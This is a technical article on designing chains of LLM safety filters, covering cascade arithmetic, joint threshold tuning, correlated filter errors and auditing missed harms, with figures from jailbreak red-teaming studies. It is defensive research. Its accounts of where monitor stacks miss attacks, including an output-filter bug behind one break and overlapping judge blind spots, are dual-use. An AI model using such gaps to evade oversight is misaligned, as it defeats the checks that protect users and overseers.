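# Safety filters in series: tuning each one separately or designing them together

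## How safety filters work in series and what can be designed jointly

A safety filter is a program that scores how harmful a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation looks and acts when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini) use filters against misuse, above all requests for help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The models learn during training to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training.

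A single safety filter is seldom enough. A small filter is cheap but makes many mistakes, while Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a filter as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. Developers therefore run several filters in series. They usually tune each one separately, which leaves open how many of the missed harms and refusals of harmless requests could have been avoided by designing the chain as a whole. Doctors who order diagnostic tests in sequence and security engineers who combine intrusion alarms face the same problem, and much of the theory comes from their fields.

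### One request, two kinds of chain

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the chatbot's answer. Both filters are language models fine-tuned for the purpose. If a user asks how to purify a certain chemical, the input filter might score the prompt at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the prompt goes through and the chatbot starts to write. The output filter then produces a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one), estimating whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If that score passes the output filter's threshold in the third paragraph, the answer stops there, and the user keeps only the text already shown.

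Either filter can end the exchange by itself. Filters in series form a block-if-any chain when a flag from any one of them blocks the item. How the chain is implemented also matters. While outside testers were attacking an early version, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. That error turned out to have caused one apparent complete break of the system.

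Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of chain at Google DeepMind. Its first filter is a probe, a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. The chatbot computes these anyway while processing a prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation. Suppose a prompt asks for a script that scans a network for open ports, which defenders need as often as attackers do. If the probe's score is low, the request goes through. If the score falls in a middle band, the request goes to a second LLM, which is instructed to judge it and makes the final decision.

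In a pure escalation cascade, a flag from an early filter only sends the item to the next filter, and the last filter decides. The Gemini chain differs because it also has an upper threshold, above which the probe's flag blocks the request without a check by another filter. Medicine has long used the pure form. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, gives HIV testing as the best-known example. A highly sensitive test comes first, and only people who test positive get a second, more specific test, which can therefore be expensive.

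### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A score becomes a decision only through the threshold. Four quantities then describe how well the decision works.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and one minus recall is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. A developer can measure recall using only harmful items and the false positive rate using only harmless items, so neither depends on how common harm is. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

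Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. It runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A filter that flags at random gives a straight diagonal, while a good filter's curve bulges towards the corner with full recall and no false positives.

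The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold, which is how many times more probable the score is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. Where the slope is 20, lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by about 20 times as much as it raises the false positive rate. The slope usually falls as the threshold is lowered further, so each additional gain in recall adds more false positives.

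Like a single filter, a chain has a recall and a false positive rate. Moving a single filter's threshold traces a curve of recall against false positive rate, but a chain has several thresholds, and moving them independently gives a cloud of points. The best settings are on the cloud's upper left edge, where recall is highest for a given false positive rate. Joint thresholds are chosen all at once for the best result of the whole chain, to try to reach that edge.

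### How the errors combine

Two filters in series have recalls r₁ and r₂, false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and missed-harm rates m₁ = 1 − r₁ and m₂ = 1 − r₂. The simplest formulas assume conditional independence, meaning that among harmful items, and separately among harmless ones, knowing one filter's score does not help predict the other's.

In a block-if-any chain of two filters, a harmful item gets through only if both filters miss it. If their errors are independent, the chain's missed-harm rate is the product of the individual rates, m₁ × m₂. A harmless item gets through only if neither filter blocks it, which happens with probability (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the filters' false positive rates. The chain's false positive rate is therefore f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, or roughly f₁ + f₂ when both rates are small. Five filters with false positive rates of 0.1% each wrongly block close to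 0.5% of harmless traffic.

An escalation cascade, by contrast, blocks an item only if every filter flags it, so the recalls multiply, and so do the false positive rates. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive both sets of formulas for medical tests, where block-if-any is the OR rule and escalation is the AND rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a study in Vienna counted a person as positive only when three tests agreed, while one in Santiago de Chile did so when any of four tests came back positive.

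The table compares the two arrangements for a pair of identical filters, each with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, on traffic where one item in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Block-if-any chain | Escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − m₁m₂ = 99% | r₁r₂ = 81% |
| False positive rate | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ ≈ 0.2% | f₁f₂ = 0.0001% |
| Traffic that reaches the second filter | 99.9% | 0.11% |

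Adding a filter to a block-if-any chain can only raise recall and the false positive rate, while adding one to a cascade lowers both. A cascade therefore never catches more than its weakest filter does. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that if an insensitive first test wrongly clears a patient, that patient never gets the second test and can't benefit from it, however good it is.

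The last row of the table covers cost. In a cascade, the second filter runs only on what the first one flags. With base rate p, this share of traffic, called the escalation rate, is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁. When harm is rare, the first term is close to zero, so the escalation rate is roughly the first filter's false positive rate. A developer can tolerate far more false positives at the first stage of a cascade, where each one adds a little computation, than in a block-if-any chain, where each one is a refusal that a user sees. If the first filter flags 5% of harmless traffic in exchange for 99% recall, and the second has 92% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the cascade catches 91% of harms and blocks 0.05% of harmless items. Both figures are better than those of either filter in the table.

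The Gemini chain has two thresholds, so it combines the formulas. Its recall is the share of harmful requests that score above the upper threshold, plus the share that score between the two thresholds multiplied by the LLM's recall on those requests. Its false positive rate has the same form.

Real filters may not follow these formulas. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of their testers' attacks against systems with more and more defences. About 14% succeeded against a chatbot with refusal training only, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% with both input and output filters. So the output filter let through about a quarter of the attacks that had survived refusal training and the input filter. These survival rates multiply whether or not the filters are independent. But the figures don't support the stronger claim that the output filter on its own would also let through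 a quarter of all attacks, which would require independence. Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional independence a strong assumption even for medical tests. If two filters tend to miss the same attacks, a block-if-any chain misses a larger share of attacks than m₁ × m₂, and if they tend to wrongly flag the same harmless requests, a cascade blocks a larger share of those requests than f₁ × f₂.

### Separate tuning and the four joint choices

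A developer can set thresholds separately in two ways. Stand-alone tuning sets each filter's threshold on all traffic, as if the other filters did not exist. For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned the second filter of one cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations when it ran by itself. Stage-by-stage tuning sets the filters' thresholds in order, tuning each filter on the items that the already tuned filters before it pass on.

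The difference can be large, because each filter changes the mix of traffic that reaches the next one. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and one of the table's filters runs first in a cascade, about one in twelve of the items it escalates is harmful. If the same filter runs first in a block-if-any chain, only about one in 100,000 of the items it passes to the second filter is harmful. A threshold that suits one of these mixes is unlikely to suit the other, and tuning the second filter on all traffic uses a mix that it won't receive in either arrangement.

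Stage-by-stage tuning accounts for what earlier filters have done but not for what later ones could do. Someone who sets the first threshold of a cascade by looking at that filter alone will probably set it too high, because they will treat its false positives as refusals even though the next filter would clear most of them.

Thresholds are the most obvious thing to design jointly, and the easiest, since the designer only has to change a few numbers and can leave the filters as they are. The designer can also design three other things jointly.

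One thing that can be designed jointly is how the chain combines scores. In the plain arrangements, each filter passes on only a yes or a no. A block-if-any chain therefore treats an item that scores just below the threshold at both filters the same as one that scores zero at both, although two near misses together may be strong evidence of harm. There are sixteen ways to turn two verdicts into one, but Böttcher and colleagues note that if both tests do better than chance, the only ones worth considering are AND, OR and relying on one of the tests alone. A chain can go beyond these rules only if its filters pass on their scores.

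The next design choice is the order of the filters. If thresholds are fixed and verdicts don't depend on position, swapping two filters changes none of the errors, because whether both or at least one flagged an item is the same in either order. But order can greatly change how much compute the filters use. Suppose one filter uses 1 unit of compute per item, another uses 100, and whichever runs first escalates 5% of traffic. A cascade that starts with the lighter filter uses 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per item, while one that starts with the heavier filter uses a little over 100. (In a block-if-any chain, nearly everything reaches both filters, so order matters much less.) A sensible first filter doesn't have to look for harm. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's monitor for biological risks starts with a fast classifier that only checks whether the subject is biology.

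The last of the four things that can be designed jointly is the filters' training. Developers normally train each filter separately on labelled examples of harmful and harmless items. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe this way, to match the labels over its whole training set, although an LLM takes over the middle band of cases in the finished chain. Joint training would fit the filters themselves, and not only their thresholds, to the result of the whole chain, so the probe could use its small capacity on the cases that no later filter will correct. This takes the most work of the four, since changing one filter may mean retraining the others.

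### What counts as a loss

The claim that separate tuning "loses performance" is meaningless without a stated objective and constraints for the chain. Suppose a chain has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate in setting A, and 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate in setting B. Out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, A misses 5 harmful requests and blocks 5,000 harmless ones, while B misses 10 and blocks 1,000. Moving from A to B means missing 5 more harmful requests but blocking 4,000 fewer harmless ones. This is a loss in performance only if one missed harm is worse than 800 needless refusals.

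One common target makes this exchange rate explicit, and asks for the lowest weighted cost of errors. Let k be the cost of flagging a harmless item and c the cost of missing a harmful one, and let F and M be the false positive rate and missed-harm rate of the whole chain. The expected cost per item is then

k(1 − p)F + c·p·M.

Rhim and Goyal (2014), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion*, use this cost for a team of decision makers who pool their votes. For two of them under the OR rule, which is the block-if-any chain, they put the combined error rates in place of F and M:

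k(1 − p)(f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂) + c·p·m₁m₂.

Because of the product m₁m₂, the best threshold for each filter depends on the threshold of the other. A miss at the first filter does harm only if the second filter also misses the item, so the value of a more sensitive first filter depends on how often the second one misses.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of false positive and missed-harm rates on a validation set. They gave the largest weight to false positives on ordinary traffic unrelated to cyberattacks.

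The other target sets a ceiling on false positives and asks for the highest recall beneath it. Statisticians name it after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who formulated hypothesis testing this way. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) contrasts it with the weighted sum and cautions that a filter's true error rates are unknown and can only be estimated from a sample. A developer therefore cannot be certain of staying below the ceiling, and can at most ask for a tuning procedure that stays below it with high probability.

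Sharma and colleagues applied this target to a whole chain. They tested combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three ceilings. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded chatbot's false positive rate. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the ceiling was 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the ceiling was a rise of 5 percentage points. The ceilings applied to the full system rather than to either filter, so the thresholds were chosen jointly in the strict sense.

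Minimizing a weighted sum of errors and capping the false positive rate are closely related targets. On a smooth ROC curve, the weighted sum is lowest where the slope equals k(1 − p)/(c·p), where k is the weight on a needless refusal, c is the weight on a missed harm, and p is the share of requests that are harmful. A ceiling also picks out a point with some slope, so every ceiling corresponds to some pair of weights. The two targets respond differently when traffic changes. If a missed harm is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a needless refusal and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the best slope is about 10. If harmful requests become twice as common, the best slope falls to about 5 and the threshold should come down, but a fixed ceiling on the false positive rate would leave it unchanged. For rare and catastrophic harms, a ceiling also avoids debate about the value of c, which may be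 why it appeals to developers, but choosing a ceiling still implies a value for c.

Either target needs a limit on resources, because without one the best choice is simply to run the largest filter on every request. The limit may be on average computation per request or on human attention. For example, a service with ten million requests a day might send every flag to human reviewers. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% produce about 10,900 flags a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly seventy full-time reviewers. A company with only twenty would have to raise the threshold, even if a lower one struck a better balance between missed harmful requests and false positives.

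### Why ceilings on false positives are so low

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, most of a filter's flags can be wrong if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter has 90% recall, it will flag an average of 0.9 harmful requests and about 10 harmless ones for every 10,000 it checks. Only about 1 in 12 flags will be correct.

Failing to expect this sort of result is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines its effect on computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, twenty of which come from two break-in attempts. Even a detector that catches every attempt needs a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real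 alarms from 66% to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's performance more than missed attacks do. He drew on studies of plant operators to argue that staff would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, though he acknowledged that nobody had tested this in computer security.

The filter whose flags are right 1 time in 12 behaves the same way. Perfect recall would raise that only to 1 in 11, while cutting its false positive rate tenfold would make almost half its flags right. How the filters are arranged matters even more. When two such filters form a block-if-any chain, about 1 flag in 21 is right. In an escalation cascade, about 99 flags in 100 are right if the filters are independent, but the cascade misses 19% of harms, compared with 1% for the block-if-any chain.

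Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show how tightly these numbers constrain a real product. Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype tuned for robustness. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, the team widened the list of permitted subjects, recalibrated the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. This version let 4.4% of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks succeed, compared with 86% without filters. The filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to serve the chatbot by 23.7%.

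Sharma and colleagues thought the rise in refusals and the added overhead were compatible with deployment. The rise amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes it as not statistically significant. But a year later Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, several of whom had worked on the first system, wrote that the refusal rate and the overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the design.

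At a million conversations a day, refusing an extra 0.38% means 3,800 more refusals. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 100 to catch, so at least 3,700 of the extra refusals would be of legitimate questions. A block-if-any chain has few ways to avoid this, because the false positives from all its filters count toward the same small limit. In Anthropic's next design, a flag from the first filter leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell to 0.05%.

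## Measuring each filter and how their mistakes overlap

When a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the second filter only has to be accurate on the items the first one flags. Before choosing any thresholds, a developer has to measure each filter by itself, then all of them on the same items to see where their mistakes overlap.

### What to measure for each filter

A developer draws a filter's ROC curve by running the filter on labelled harmful and harmless items and saving each item's score, not just the verdict. The developer can then try other thresholds without rerunning the filter.

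The curve depends on the test items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open-weight chatbot. One flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. At the same threshold, it blocked all 100 harmful prompts that ended in a fixed adversarial string and none of 100 harmful prompts that an attack program had wrapped in fluent sentences. False positive rates also varied with the test items. The team set a probe to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, the chatbot refused 8% on its own and 26% with the probe added.

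A filter's place in the chain also affects which items it receives. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that detect made-up citations, the first stage of a cascade settles 882 of 1,119 entries and forwards 237. If someone tested the second stage on all 1,119, almost four fifths of the entries would be ones it never receives in use.

The developer also needs to measure how much computation and delay each filter adds per item, using only the items that reach it. If long conversations are more likely to trigger escalation, the second filter will use more computation and take longer per item than its averages on all traffic suggest.

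### When two filters miss the same items

Suppose filter A misses 200 of 1,000 harmful items and filter B misses 100. If their errors are independent, B misses a tenth of the 200 that A misses, so 20 items get past both. If B instead misses 60 of those 200, three times as many items get past both.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| A misses | 140 | 60 | 200 |
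| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A block-if-any chain of A and B then misses 60 harmful items, three times as many as it would if their mistakes were independent, and its recall is 94% instead of 98%. Testing A and B separately would not reveal this. B misses 10% of all harmful items, but 30% of those that A misses and 5% of those that A flags.

The share of harmful items that both filters miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of the misses:

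P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. In the example, the product is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. The square root is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so ρ is 0.04/0.12, or one third. This overlap is worse than one third suggests, because ρ can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. B misses only 100 items, so at most 100 can get past both filters, which would make ρ two thirds. The example is therefore halfway between independence and the worst case.

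The formula only holds if both filters judge the same items. Red-teamers, testers who look for ways around a system's defences, often attack each filter separately, so the prompt that beats A is not the one that beats B. Comparing the two sets of results can show that both filters are weak on the same topics, but not that one prompt would pass both. Even the overlap in topics may have little to do with the filters, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice with no safeguard in place, the two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation above that by more than the measurement noise.

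Alotaibi and Ahmed found another problem when they ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the prompts, so the chatbot gave the same answers with either of them as with no safeguard. This gave the two a correlation of 1, which could be mistaken for total overlap between two mechanisms. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including a run without any safeguard in every such comparison.

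### Why overlap helps one arrangement and hurts the other

Overlap in the harmful items that two filters miss hurts a block-if-any chain but helps an escalation cascade, where both filters have to flag a harmful item to catch it. A cascade of A and B catches 760 of the 1,000 harmful items, while independent filters with the same miss rates would catch 720.

Overlap on harmless items has the opposite effects. A block-if-any chain refuses fewer requests in total, but a cascade clears fewer false positives. The table gives the formulas for independent filters with a correction for overlap, where cov is the covariance on the kind of item in that row.

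| | Block-if-any chain | Escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − m₁m₂ − cov | (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + cov |
| False positive rate | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − cov | f₁f₂ + cov |

When false positives are rare, even a moderate correlation makes the cascade's false positive rate much higher than the product f₁f₂. If two filters each have 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the cascade blocks one harmless item in a million when the filters are independent, but about one in 3,000 when their false positives have a correlation of one third. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the share of the cascade's flags that are correct falls from 99% to about 20%. The same correlation would lower a block-if-any chain's false positive rate only from 0.2% to 0.17%.

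Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured overlap on 100 harmless prompts. When they tested seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused under at least one, fewer than the 81 expected if the refusals were independent. But when they ran all seven together, the system refused 83. Two of the safeguards change how the chatbot generates its answer, and combined with the rest they caused 23 refusals that no safeguard had caused alone. Filters that only score text shouldn't interact like this, but a developer can check by testing the assembled chain.

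*HALLMARK* gives results for three sources that each either confirm a citation or fail to find it. Flagging a citation when any source fails to find it catches 83.5% of made-up citations, and flagging it only when all three fail catches 25.1%. If the three checks were independent and together caught 83.5%, all three would flag the same citation at most about 9% of the time, so they overlap heavily on made-up citations. On genuine citations, the two rules have false positive rates of 72.9% and 4.9%. Independent checks could produce up to 4.4% under the second rule, so there is little sign of overlap on genuine citations. A developer therefore can't use the overlap on either type of citation to infer the overlap on the other.

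### How much evidence a second filter adds

Overlap also determines how much a developer can trust a flag that two filters agree on. A yes-or-no flag's likelihood ratio is the filter's recall divided by its false positive rate. Multiplying the odds that an item is harmful by this ratio gives the odds after the flag. If the filters in a cascade are independent, each further flag multiplies the odds again by that filter's ratio.

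Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply this to automated red-teaming, where a program must decide which attacks on a chatbot worked. In their worked model, 5% of attacks succeed, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. A simple scorer that looks for telltale phrases flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a flag, the odds are 3 to 19, so only 14% of flagged attacks actually succeeded. They then pass the flagged attacks to an LLM judge with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate, a ratio of 8.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 25.5, and 57% of the attacks flagged by both the scorer and the judge actually succeeded.

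This gain shrinks if the judge repeats the scorer's mistakes. If the judge copies the scorer's verdict on half the items and judges the rest independently, it confirms 92.5% of the real successes and 55% of the scorer's false positives. Its likelihood ratio drops from 8.5 to 1.7, and only 21% of the surviving flags are correct. If it always copies the scorer, its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. Noumi and colleagues warn that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. They recommend a second stage that comes from another company, uses a different kind of evidence, or is a fixed rule.

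In a chain that blocks an item if any filter flags it, the evidence from independent clearances multiplies. When a filter with 90% recall and a low false positive rate clears an item, the odds that the item is harmful fall about tenfold. If two such filters clear it and their mistakes are independent, the odds fall about a hundredfold. If their misses have a correlation of one third, 4% of harmful items get past both filters instead of 1%, so the odds fall only about 25-fold. Dependence also makes the best thresholds much harder to compute.

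### How often language models make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents, programs that can run commands and change files, miss the same harmful actions. Yang tested a set of 174 hand-written pattern-matching rules and four LLM judges on the same 560 harmful actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of these two judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

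Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The misses of a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the other four judges, which came from two American companies. This is evidence against the advice to look for another provider, at least for general-purpose chat models, and in favour of using a different kind of check.

But a different kind of check still has to be good at the task. The rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written for. On an outside dataset where every check missed most of the harmful commands, the overlap between the rules' mistakes and the judges' was about halfway between none and total. Yang also stresses that failing to detect a correlation doesn't prove independence, and that no attacker was adapting to the checks.

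A filter's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but any three of the judges would already have stopped every additional harmful action these rules caught. The accuracy figures also varied more between rounds of testing than the overlap did. One judge, recorded as the same model version both times, wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round and 76 in another, while the correlations between the judges' misses stayed in much the same range.

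Yang's results also depend on whether actions sent to human review count as caught. One judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review, so its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. They should count only if a human is there to review them.

Other studies find similar overlap outside safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine models are worth 9/(1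 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6. Items that people disagree on could explain some of the overlap, but Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to them.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. These percentages can't be converted directly into ρ, because a yes-or-no filter has only one way to be wrong about an item. Still, the pattern suggests that two very good models may be less independent as filters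 than two mediocre ones.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of overlapping mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model got 90.5%.

All these comparisons are between systems that take text as input. A probe uses the chatbot's activations instead. Cunningham and colleagues report how strongly a probe's scores correlate with those of a separate classifier. This correlation matters most when a chain combines scores.

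### The harms that nobody labels

To measure overlap, a developer needs labels for items that the first filter missed. A running cascade produces almost none, because the second filter and the human reviewers receive only what the first filter escalates. If the developer collects labels only from them, every known harmful item will be one that the first filter caught, and that filter's recall will look perfect.

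*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses an audit with this problem. To check a classifier that labels job postings as remote or not, researchers drew 1,000 postings at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged as remote. Nine of them weren't, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.9%. Nobody read the other 974, so the classifier's recall is unknown. It would be 100% if none of those postings was remote, but 17 out of 27, or 63%, if ten were.

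In medicine, this is called verification bias. *Bayesian ROC surface estimation under verification bias* (2018) explains that patients with high scores on a screening test are more likely to get the definitive test, so ignoring patients who didn't get the definitive test biases estimates of how well the screening works.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how much a cascade can underestimate its own error rate. In the cascade it studied, a small model solved maths problems and another model checked the answers, sending rejected ones to a stronger model. Over several rounds of retraining, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% according to the checker, but was between 14% and 32% when measured against an answer key the cascade couldn't access. The result comes from a single training run on maths, not from a safety filter, but a safety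 cascade measured only by its own filters has the same weakness.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the items that the first filter cleared. When misses are rare, a simple random sample must be large. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives one missed violation in 1,000 items as typical for online platforms. An auditor would have to label about 96,000 cleared items to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence.

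Misuse of chatbots may be much rarer. Suppose a service gets ten million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its first filter escalates 5% of all requests, including 800 of the harmful ones. The other 200 are among the 9.5 million cleared requests, or one in 47,500. Auditors who checked 10,000 random cleared requests each day would find a harmful one about every five days.

Weighted sampling makes better use of the same effort. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It is more likely to sample an item if the item has many views or a high risk score, and it divides each result by the item's chance of selection to remove the resulting bias. A small constant in the formula gives every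 item some chance, because no weighting can correct for items that the audit could never pick. For a cascade, the estimate of missed harms is

missed harms ≈ sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful items that the audit finds,

where πᵢ is the chance that the audit picks item i.

Suppose the 95,000 cleared requests with the highest scores contain 180 of the 200 missed harms, and the other 9.4 million contain 20. The auditors label 5,000 from each group. Each harm they find in the high-scoring group counts as 19, and each one in the low-scoring group counts as about 1,900. They find nine or ten harms a day, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would find one every five days. The standard error of the daily estimate falls from about 440 to 200, and a simple random sample would need more than four times as many labels to match that. One day's estimate is still too noisy to use, but the average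 over a month has a standard error of about 37. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where the auditors would find no harms in about seven months out of ten.

Mistakes in the labels can ruin the estimate. Dobi and colleagues use an LLM as the labeller and calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are wrong. In the chatbot example, that labeller would wrongly flag about five requests a day in the low-scoring group. Each counts as 1,900, so these errors would add more than 9,000 false missed harms to the daily estimate. Experts should therefore confirm every positive, which is feasible because there are only about twenty a day.

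If the developer also runs every filter on every audited item, they can see which harms several filters all miss. The same weights correct for the sampling.

### How many items a test needs

False positive rates are easier to measure because harmless traffic is plentiful, but the allowed rates are so low that the tests still have to be large. If a filter flags a fraction f of harmless items, the chance that it flags none of n such items is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n ≈ 3/f. For a rate of 0.05%, n is about 6,000, so a developer who sees no false alarms in 6,000 harmless items can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%. Each false alarm in the test raises the number of items needed to support that claim.

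| Claim, at 95% confidence | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Rate below 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

A good filter can easily fail the smallest test. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01% has only a 55% chance of raising no false alarms on 6,000 harmless items, so it makes sense to plan for a larger sample. The probe that flagged 1% of general instructions showed that the result only holds for traffic like the sample.

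Joint errors are rarer still. In one of Yang's datasets, the rules and each judge had no joint misses among 129 harmful actions. This result only rules out joint miss rates above about 2.3%, and two independent filters that each miss 10% would have a joint miss rate of 1%.

If two filters each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless items, testing about 9,000 harmless items and finding none flagged by both is enough to rule out a correlation of one third between their mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, both filters would flag only one harmless item in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about three million harmless items with none flagged by both.

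## When setting thresholds one at a time loses performance

Unlike a filter used alone, a filter in a chain often doesn't change what happens to an item, because another filter would have blocked or cleared it anyway. Its best threshold therefore depends on the other filters' error rates, which depend on their own thresholds. Setting each threshold separately ignores this dependence, which can greatly reduce the chain's recall or have no effect on it, depending on how the filters are arranged and which constraint limits the chain.

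### How each filter's errors enter the other's threshold

Rhim and Goyal's expected cost for a block-if-any chain puts a price of k on each needless refusal and c on each missed harm. Dividing it by c·p, where p is the base rate, doesn't move the best thresholds and leaves a simpler expression:

λ(1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)) + m₁m₂, where λ = k(1 − p)/(c·p).

λ is the number of percentage points of recall the developer would give up to lower the chain's false positive rate by one point.

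Now raise the first filter's threshold t₁ by a tiny amount. A thin slice of items that the filter used to flag gets past it. Say this slice contains a share g₁ of all harmless items and a share h₁ of all harmful ones. The harmless items in the slice escape a refusal only if the second filter clears them too, so the chain gains λ·g₁(1 − f₂). The harmful ones do damage only if the second filter also misses them, so the chain loses h₁·m₂. At the best threshold, the gain equals the loss. The ratio h₁/g₁ is the likelihood ratio of the score at the threshold, written L₁(t₁), and the same argument works for the second filter:

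L₁(t₁) = λ · (1 − f₂)/m₂

L₂(t₂) = λ · (1 − f₁)/m₁.

In an escalation cascade, the first filter's verdict matters only if the second filter flags the item. The conditions become

L₁(t₁) = λ · f₂/r₂

L₂(t₂) = λ · f₁/r₁.

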